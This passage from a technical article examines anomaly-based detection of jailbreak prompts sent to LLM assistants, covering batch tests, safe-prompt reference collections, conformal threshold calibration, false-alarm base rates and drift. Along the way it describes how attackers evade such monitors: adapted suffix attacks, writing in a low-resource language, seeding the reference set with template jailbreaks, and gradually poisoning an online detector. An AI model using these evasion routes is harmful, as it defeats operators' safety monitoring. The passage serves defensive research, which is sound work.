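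Examining prompts in batches can also reveal repetition. Someone searching for a working jailbreak may send hundreds of variants of one request, which look unremarkable individually but form a dense cluster that ordinary traffic lacks.

*Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety* (ICML 2026) applies this idea to a model's hidden states, using only an attack-free reference. Its test adapts to the data instead of checking for a fixed pattern, and it detected a set of Llama 3 jailbreaks significantly better than standard two-sample tests. It also identifies the directions in activation space that account for the difference. These revealed two nearly unrelated groups of jailbreaks: prompts that wrap the request in elaborate scaffolding and prompts that ask directly. Benign prompts divide the same way, so an operator could not treat either direction as a sign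 of attack in itself.

A batch test delays detection. If attacks make up 1% of traffic instead of 10%, they shift the mean by a tenth as much, so the test needs 100 times as many prompts for the same power, or 100,000 in the example above. A bank that receives 10,000 messages a day would wait ten days for a result, and the assistant would have answered all the attacks by then.

An alarm about a batch also doesn't identify the attacker. *Failing Loudly* (2018), a study of tests for changes in data, treats detecting a change and finding the examples responsible as separate goals. The directions found by the ICML test could help rank the prompts in a flagged batch, but the operator would still need to connect them to accounts. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) tested a monitor that carries information across conversations, in streams with 10 or 100 times as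 many benign conversations as harmful ones. The monitor caught more attacks than one without memory, and caught them earlier, but the paper concludes that it "does not solve distributed cyber misuse".

A batch may also differ from the reference for harmless reasons, such as a new account or ordinary changes in traffic over time. *Test for non-negligible adverse shifts* (2021) warns that two-sample tests react to minor, harmless differences. It proposes testing whether the new sample has substantively worse outlier scores than the reference, instead of whether the two are equal. This test would ignore many small changes, but a large group of new, harmless prompts could still have high outlier scores.

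### What belongs in the safe collection

The collection's contents seem to matter more than its size. T3 reached an AUROC of about 0.90 with only 1,000 safe prompts. A narrow collection makes unfamiliar topics easy to detect. When Ganguly and colleagues used mathematics problems as the safe set and questions about philosophy, literature or cooking as the anomalies, nearly every method they tried separated the two almost perfectly.

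The same sensitivity produces false alarms when the users are broader than the collection. Chen and colleagues tested FREQMASK-KM on two harmless datasets that were missing from its safe set, one of everyday sentence completions and one of ordinary requests for help. At a threshold that flagged 5% of familiar safe inputs, it flagged these shares of the unfamiliar ones:

| Model | Harmless unfamiliar inputs flagged |
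|---|---|
| GPT-oss 20B | 12% |
| Llama 3 8B | 16% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 62% |
| Ministral 8B | 73% |
| Qwen3 8B | 83% |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 92% |

With these inputs counted as legitimate, the AUROC fell to between 0.27 and 0.75, and was below 0.5 on three models. The new inputs explain only part of the drop. The share of unsafe inputs caught at the 5% threshold was also much lower than in the main experiment, perhaps because this test pooled the unsafe categories instead of averaging over them.

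A small labelled sample restored most of the lost performance. The researchers labelled 1% of the unsafe inputs (about 3,100) and 1% of the unfamiliar harmless ones (about 540), then used them to rescale the scores in each cluster. FREQMASK-KM's AUROC rose to at least 0.96, and it flagged at most 4% of the unfamiliar harmless inputs. This worked because unsafe and unfamiliar harmless inputs mostly fell into different clusters. But the labels came from the same two datasets as the test, so the rescaling might not help with a third kind of harmless input. It also requires unsafe examples, which the original detector did not need.

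The other remedy is to add harmless prompts to the collection. For OR-Bench, a test of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, Ganguly and colleagues replaced their general corpus with 3,500 such prompts. T3 then missed 22% to 25% of the toxic prompts at a false positive rate of 5%, while Llama Guard missed 15%. They did not report the result with the general corpus, so it is unclear how much the replacement helped. Adding harmless prompts can also make attacks harder to detect. If the collection includes harmless role play so that playful customers don't trigger alarms, the role-play jailbreak will also be closer to safe prompts.

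Undetected attacks in the collection do similar harm. In T3, a single jailbreak in an otherwise empty region has a large ball because its neighbours are distant, and any prompt inside that ball gets a precision of 1. The density feature limits the harm, because such a prompt falls into one safe ball, while an ordinary prompt falls into about five. Six jailbreaks from the same template would do more harm because, with k = 5, each has the other five as its nearest neighbours. A seventh from that template could then fall into all six balls and look entirely typical.

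The direct evidence on contamination is weak. Ganguly and colleagues used hh-rlhf, an Anthropic dataset in which people chose the better of two responses. They treated the chosen responses as safe and the rejected ones as harmful, and no method separated them much better than chance. They attribute this to contamination in the safe examples, some of which contained lists of profanities. But the two responses in a pair often differ by only a few words, so embeddings would fail to separate them even if the collection were clean. Adding a known number of attacks to a clean corpus and measuring how much detection worsens would distinguish between the two explanations. The paper's appendix also lists hh-rlhf as a source of the main safe corpus, although the main text leaves it out.

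Even a broad, clean collection can only show that a prompt is unusual. Ganguly and colleagues argue that adversarial prompts must depart from natural language to work. Their best evidence is a test on HILL, a method that rewrites harmful requests as a student's innocent-sounding questions. T3 caught 44 of 46 such jailbreaks with 1,250 Dolly prompts as the reference. With so few attacks, the true miss rate could be as high as 15%. The safe test prompts also came from Dolly, so T3 may have flagged the attacks for their student framing. Genuine questions from chemistry students would have been a better control.

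Another of their tests, on WildGuardMix, used labels that equate unusual with unsafe. They counted a prompt as harmful if it was harmful or adversarial in style. When T3 flagged a harmless prompt written like a jailbreak, that therefore counted as a success, though the prompt's author would consider it a false alarm.

*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) proves a limit on how well any such detector can catch accounts that secretly cooperate to copy a model by querying it. Suppose a harmless group whose queries follow the same distribution as theirs appears in a given week with probability π, independently of other traffic. A test with a weekly false alarm rate of at most α then detects the cooperating accounts with probability at most α/π, because it must flag the harmless group just as often. If a university class sends such queries in one week out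 of five and the operator accepts a false alarm rate of 1%, no test can catch the cooperating accounts more than 5% of the time.

Whether it is fair to treat unusual prompts as unsafe also depends on the system's purpose. Chen and colleagues note that some researchers count any input outside a system's intended domain as unsafe, even if it is harmless. By that standard, a bank's detector should flag the pancake recipe. Flagging it would be a mistake for a general assistant, which people may ask about anything.

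## Setting the threshold and testing the choice

The detector scores each prompt using the reference distribution, but the operator still has to decide which scores raise an alarm. The operator collects legitimate traffic, uses it to set a threshold, checks error rates for different groups of users, tests the detector on attacks, and recalibrates as traffic changes. The order matters because a detection rate means little without the false positive rate at the same threshold.

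### Collecting legitimate traffic

The calibration set should be a random sample of the traffic the detector will see. For example, a bank that samples only one day of traffic will miss the questions customers ask at the end of the tax year.

The sample must also be separate from the text used to fit the normal model. A language model usually assigns a lower NLL to its own training prompts than to similar new ones. If the bank calibrated on those prompts, the threshold would be too low for new messages and the FPR would exceed the target. Testing requires a third sample, separate from both.

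Each calibration score should correspond to one possible alarm. A windowed filter flags a prompt if any window exceeds the threshold, so a prompt's calibration score should be that of its highest-scoring window. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko and colleagues) instead set its threshold on ten million separate eight-token windows, so its nominal 0.1% false-alarm rate applied to each window, and a 30-token prompt has 23 of them. The rate on 27,630 whole Alpaca prompts was still about 0.1%, perhaps because instructions are tidier than web pages, but an operator can't count on that. Similarly, if each message in a 20-message conversation has an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, the conversation has about a 2% chance of at least one.

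### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration sets the threshold by ranking a new score among the calibration scores. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, analyse the method in detail. With n calibration prompts, and high scores meaning anomalous, the p-value of a new prompt x is

p(x) = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as x's) / (n + 1)

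The detector flags x if p(x) is no greater than the target FPR.

Suppose a legitimate prompt comes from the same source as 999 calibration prompts. If there are no ties, each of the 1,000 prompts is equally likely to have the highest score, so the new prompt scores highest with probability 1/1,000. If it does, its p-value is (1 + 0) / 1,000 = 0.001, the smallest the formula can produce with 999 calibration prompts. A target FPR of 0.1% therefore needs at least 999 calibration prompts. With 500, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.002, so the detector would never raise an alarm at that target. The argument works for any score, including perplexity, a likelihood ratio or the distance to a collection of safe prompts.

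*Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)* (2024) points out that the p-value is almost the same as the FPR measured on the calibration set. The added 1 in the p-value formula corrects for the calibration set's limited size. A threshold at the highest of 999 calibration scores has a measured FPR of zero, while the formula gives a more believable 0.1%.

The guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets an operator might have drawn. Bates and colleagues warn that it can fail for a large fraction of practitioners, those with "unlucky" sets. As *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) notes, the true rate for a particular set follows a beta distribution. For independent prompts without tied scores and a target of 0.1%, that gives these ranges:

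| Calibration prompts | Score used as threshold | True FPR for 95% of calibration sets |
|---|---|---|
| 999 | Highest | 0.003% to 0.37% |
| 9,999 | 10th highest | 0.05% to 0.17% |
| 99,999 | 100th highest | 0.08% to 0.12% |

With 999 calibration prompts, 37% of calibration sets give a true false positive rate (FPR) above the target, and 14% give one more than double the target. Bates and colleagues offer a stricter guarantee that holds for a chosen share of calibration sets, but a detector that uses it can catch fewer anomalies. In the simplest case, an operator who sets the threshold at the highest of 2,995 scores can be 95% confident that the true FPR is at most 0.1%.

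The average guarantee depends on exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the calibration prompts and the new legitimate prompt would not change their joint probability. Independent draws from an unchanging source are exchangeable. The condition fails if the bank launches a product and customers start typing its name, or if the operator calibrates on English messages and then opens the service in Finland. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) interprets an outlier alarm as a rejection of exchangeability with the calibration data, so either an attack or the new product could be the cause.

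Undetected attacks in the calibration set usually make the detector too lenient. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, measured this with ordinary photographs as the normal data, images from six other collections as anomalies, and a target FPR of 1%:

| Anomalies in calibration set | FPR with the set as it is | Detection, relative to a clean set | FPR after deleting the highest scores |
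|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 86% | 1.7% |
| 3% | 0.5% | 65% | 2.7% |
| 5% | 0.4% | 51% | 3.6% |

Deleting the highest scores raises the FPR because some of them belong to unusual but legitimate inputs. Labelling the 50 highest-scoring examples by hand and removing only the real anomalies worked much better, recovering between 91% and all of the clean set's detection rate with an FPR of at most 1%. Labelling 50 random examples and calibrating on only the normal ones produced no alarms, because even if all 50 were normal, the smallest possible p-value would be 1/51, or about 2%.

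This pattern depends on the anomalies scoring high. Fluent jailbreaks often don't score high under a perplexity filter, so they would barely move its threshold. If they made up 5% of the calibration set and all scored below the threshold, a target false positive rate of 1% would give a true rate of about 1.05%.

Calibrating the threshold controls false alarms, but it can't make a weak score informative. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (July 2026), Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues calibrated a single threshold for monitoring a model's output as it appears. The monitor raises an alarm the first time a safety score falls below the threshold. This rule was competitive with more elaborate sequential tests and raised alarms earlier.

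In one experiment, a small model solved mathematics problems, and the monitor used either the lowest token log-probability in each step or the score of a separate model trained to check the steps. At a false alarm rate of about 30%, the monitor caught around half of the wrong solutions using log-probabilities and more than 90% using the trained checker. Mathematical errors are not attacks, so the gap may be a different size for prompts. The lowest false alarm rate that Schirmer and colleagues targeted was 5%, which would be far too high for a busy assistant if every alarm led to a refusal.

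### Error rates by group

A threshold calibrated on all traffic controls the average rate across customers, which can hide a very high rate for some of them. Suppose 98% of a bank's messages are in English and 2% are in Finnish, and the word-pair filter flags them at the rates measured earlier for those languages. For every 10,000 legitimate messages, the results are:

| Language | Messages | FPR | False alarms |
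|---|---|---|---|
| English | 9,800 | 0.3% | 29 |
| Finnish | 200 | 68.7% | 137 |
| All | 10,000 | 1.7% | 167 |

Finnish speakers account for about 82% of the false alarms, even though the pooled rate is only 1.7%. A stricter pooled target might not solve this, because a filter could flag half of all Finnish messages and still have a pooled FPR of 1% if it flagged no English ones.

These rates are only illustrative. Boreiko and colleagues obtained them by translating 300 harmful requests, and the English rate is based on a single rejection. Even a group with no false alarms in 300 messages could have a true false-alarm rate of about 1%.

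The operator could calibrate a separate threshold for each language. A 0.1% target would require 999 legitimate Finnish messages, and because Finnish makes up 2% of traffic, the bank would have to collect about 50,000 messages to get them. The Finnish threshold would also have to be much higher, which might let garbled suffixes through. An attacker could exploit this by writing in Finnish. If no threshold separates attacks from legitimate Finnish messages, the operator needs a different reference for Finnish.

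Earlier results suggest checking very short messages, code and pasted documents as well as language. The operator should also read a random sample of alarms, because there will be affected groups that nobody thought to measure. In the Finnish example, reading 20 alarms would almost certainly reveal the problem.

### How many alarms are real

Attacks are rare in most traffic, so even a small FPR can produce far more false alarms than real ones. Suppose an assistant receives a million prompts, of which 100 are attacks:

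| Attacks caught | FPR | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 80 | 9,999 | 0.8% |
| 80% | 0.1% | 80 | 1,000 | 7% |
| 80% | 0.01% | 80 | 100 | 44% |
| 100% | 1% | 100 | 9,999 | 1.0% |

Catching every attack instead of 80% hardly changes the share of alarms that are real, while cutting the FPR by a factor of ten raises that share ninefold. For half of the alarms to be real at 80% detection, the FPR would have to be about 0.008%. Conformal calibration at that FPR needs at least 12,499 legitimate prompts.

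Axelsson (1999) made this argument about attacks on computer networks in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. He imagined a site with a million log records a day and two intrusions, each affecting ten records. Even if the detector caught all 20 of those records, a false alarm rate of 0.1% would mean only about 2% of alarms were real. He expected the security officer would soon learn to ignore the alarms.

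A rare-event alarm can still be useful. At an FPR of 1%, it raises the probability that a prompt is an attack from 0.01% to 0.8%, about an 80-fold increase. That probability is high enough to justify sending the prompt to a stronger classifier, as in the gating arrangements described earlier, but far too low to justify suspending an account. The operator therefore has to decide what an alarm will trigger before choosing the target FPR.

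### Comparing two references

Researchers often compare detectors by AUROC, which averages performance over every possible FPR, including rates no operator would accept. *Is AUC the best measure for practical comparison of anomaly detectors?* (Škvára, Pevný and Šmídl, 2023) reports that antivirus experts put the tolerable FPR at around one in 10,000 or lower.

Suppose a bank is choosing between two references. With reference X, 60% of attacks score above every legitimate prompt, and the other 40% have the same score distribution as legitimate prompts. Its AUROC is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.80. With reference Y, every attack scores above 95% of legitimate prompts but below the remaining 5%, which are in Finnish or contain code. Its AUROC is 0.95. At an FPR of 0.1%, X catches 60% of attacks and Y catches none.

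Very high AUROCs don't remove the problem. *A Survey on Detection of LLMs-Generated Content* (2023) notes that two detectors with an AUROC of 0.99 can differ substantially in practice. At an FPR of 0.1%, a detector with that AUROC could catch anywhere from none to about 99% of attacks.

Comparing detectors at their default thresholds can also mislead. *REALIS* (2026), a test of detectors for AI-generated images, found that some flagged under 1% of real photographs and others more than half. On its hardest images, the rankings by F1 and AUROC had a correlation of only 0.35. The detector ranked second by F1 flagged 59% of the real photographs.

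It is fairer to set each reference's threshold at the same FPR on the same legitimate prompts, then count the attacks each one catches. Boreiko and colleagues set thresholds this way when they compared the word-pair table with the defended model's windowed perplexity. Each filter passed 99.9% of the same instructions, and the adapted attack succeeded 62% of the time against either. Whole-prompt perplexity gave the same result, but they tested it with attacks designed to pass the windowed filter, so an attack built for it might do better.

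They also varied the threshold of the word-pair filter. At a nominal FPR of 5%, the attack's success rate rarely exceeded 25%. Changing the threshold therefore had a larger effect than changing the reference distribution, and comparing one filter at 5% with another at 0.1% would have wrongly attributed the threshold's effect to the reference distribution.

Sample size limits what such a test can show. If a detector flags one of 1,000 legitimate prompts, its true FPR could plausibly be anywhere from 0.003% to 0.56%, so a comparison at 0.1% needs tens of thousands of prompts. Running both references on the same attacks lets the operator count the attacks that only one of them catches. If X alone catches 12 and Y alone catches three, a difference this large would arise by chance about 3.5% of the time.

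The test should include attack families not used in tuning. CPD Online, for example, no longer outperformed windowed perplexity on families left out when its threshold was set. Škvára and colleagues found nearly all of their performance measures uninformative when the anomalies used to choose a detector differed from those it later encountered. The exception was the volume of input space that a detector accepts at a given FPR, but this is hard to estimate in many dimensions. It would also be a questionable guide for text, because measuring volume amounts to testing the detector on uniform noise, which fluent jailbreaks do not resemble.

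The attackers in the test should also know the reference. The two suffix-search attacks that Boreiko and colleagues tested had a success rate of effectively zero against the word-pair filter until they were adapted to it. The stronger one then reached the 82% average reported earlier. An operator who had tested only the original attacks would have thought the problem solved. Keeping the reference secret is a weak defence, since an attacker can download the same public language models and approximate the bank's traffic from its help pages.

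### When traffic and attacks change

A detector that passes these tests can still get worse later. Piet, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 ordinary prompts dated from February to December 2023. They trained a three-billion-parameter language model to classify prompts, using labelled data from the first month. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

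They then retrained the classifier every week, either with human labels or with the previous week's classifier supplying the labels:

| Training | Caught at 1% FPR | Caught at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| First month only | 98.0% | 95.8% |
| Weekly, human labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Weekly, classifier's own labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |

At an FPR of 0.1%, retraining the classifier on its own labels cut the share of missed jailbreaks from about 4% to 0.3%, with no human labelling after the first month. But with only one week of human labels, the self-trained classifier could not reach an FPR of 0.1%. At an FPR of 0.3%, it caught 97.3% of jailbreaks, compared with 99.8% when people kept supplying labels.

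These results apply to jailbreaks that change gradually. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks combined 76 templates from one website with different harmful requests, so the classifier was repeatedly given prompts very similar to those it had already trained on. It caught only 14% of Greedy Coordinate Gradient attacks and 10% of AutoDAN attacks that produced harmful answers, because neither kind was in its training data. Piet and colleagues also assumed that attackers did not adapt to the detector. At an FPR of 0.1%, the detector flags fewer than 20 of their ordinary prompts, so the exact threshold is uncertain.

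Likelihood scores also need regular checks, but the classifier's figures do not apply to them. Retraining helps a classifier because the prompts it flags become new examples of attacks. A detector with only a normal model cannot use such examples. It also never learned the old jailbreaks, so it is less affected when attackers abandon them. Its main risk is a change in legitimate traffic, such as a new product name that raises every customer's NLL. The closest equivalent to the classifier is a likelihood ratio whose comparison model learns from flagged prompts, like the ratio fitted to spam, but Piet and colleagues did not test one.

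Recalibrating on live traffic can also make the detector miss attacks. Suppose the bank receives 100,000 messages a week and resets its threshold so that the top 0.1% would have raised an alarm. One week, 500 garbled attacks arrive, all scoring higher than any customer's message. The 100 highest scores then all belong to attacks, so the new threshold would let through about 80% of similar attacks the following week. Because recalibrating on unlabelled traffic holds the alarm rate constant, not the FPR, the bank would still get about 100 alarms and see no sign of a problem.

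Discarding flagged messages before recalibrating causes the opposite problem. Even with no attacks, each update removes the most unusual customers and lowers the threshold. The FPR would rise from 0.1% to 0.2% after one update, 0.3% after two, and about 5% within a year. Reviewing the highest-scoring messages by hand, as Bashari and colleagues did, avoids both errors, and 100 messages a week is manageable.

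Refitting the normal model is riskier, because an attacker can try to influence what it learns. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) studies a detector that flags inputs far from the average of earlier traffic. By adding traffic, attackers can gradually shift that average until an attack looks normal. If the detector averages only a fixed number of recent inputs, the effort required grows in proportion to the shift. If it averages all past inputs, the effort grows exponentially, but the detector adapts poorly to legitimate change.

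Kloft and Laskov proved that capping the attacker's share of the traffic strictly limits the shift. Their bounds don't apply directly to a language model fitted to a bank's logs, but the bank can still limit how much any one account contributes to the training data. Someone with many accounts could get around that limit, so the bank should also keep a fixed set of known attacks and rerun it at the same FPR before each update goes live. If the updated detector misses attacks that the old one caught, the bank can keep the old model while it looks for the cause.
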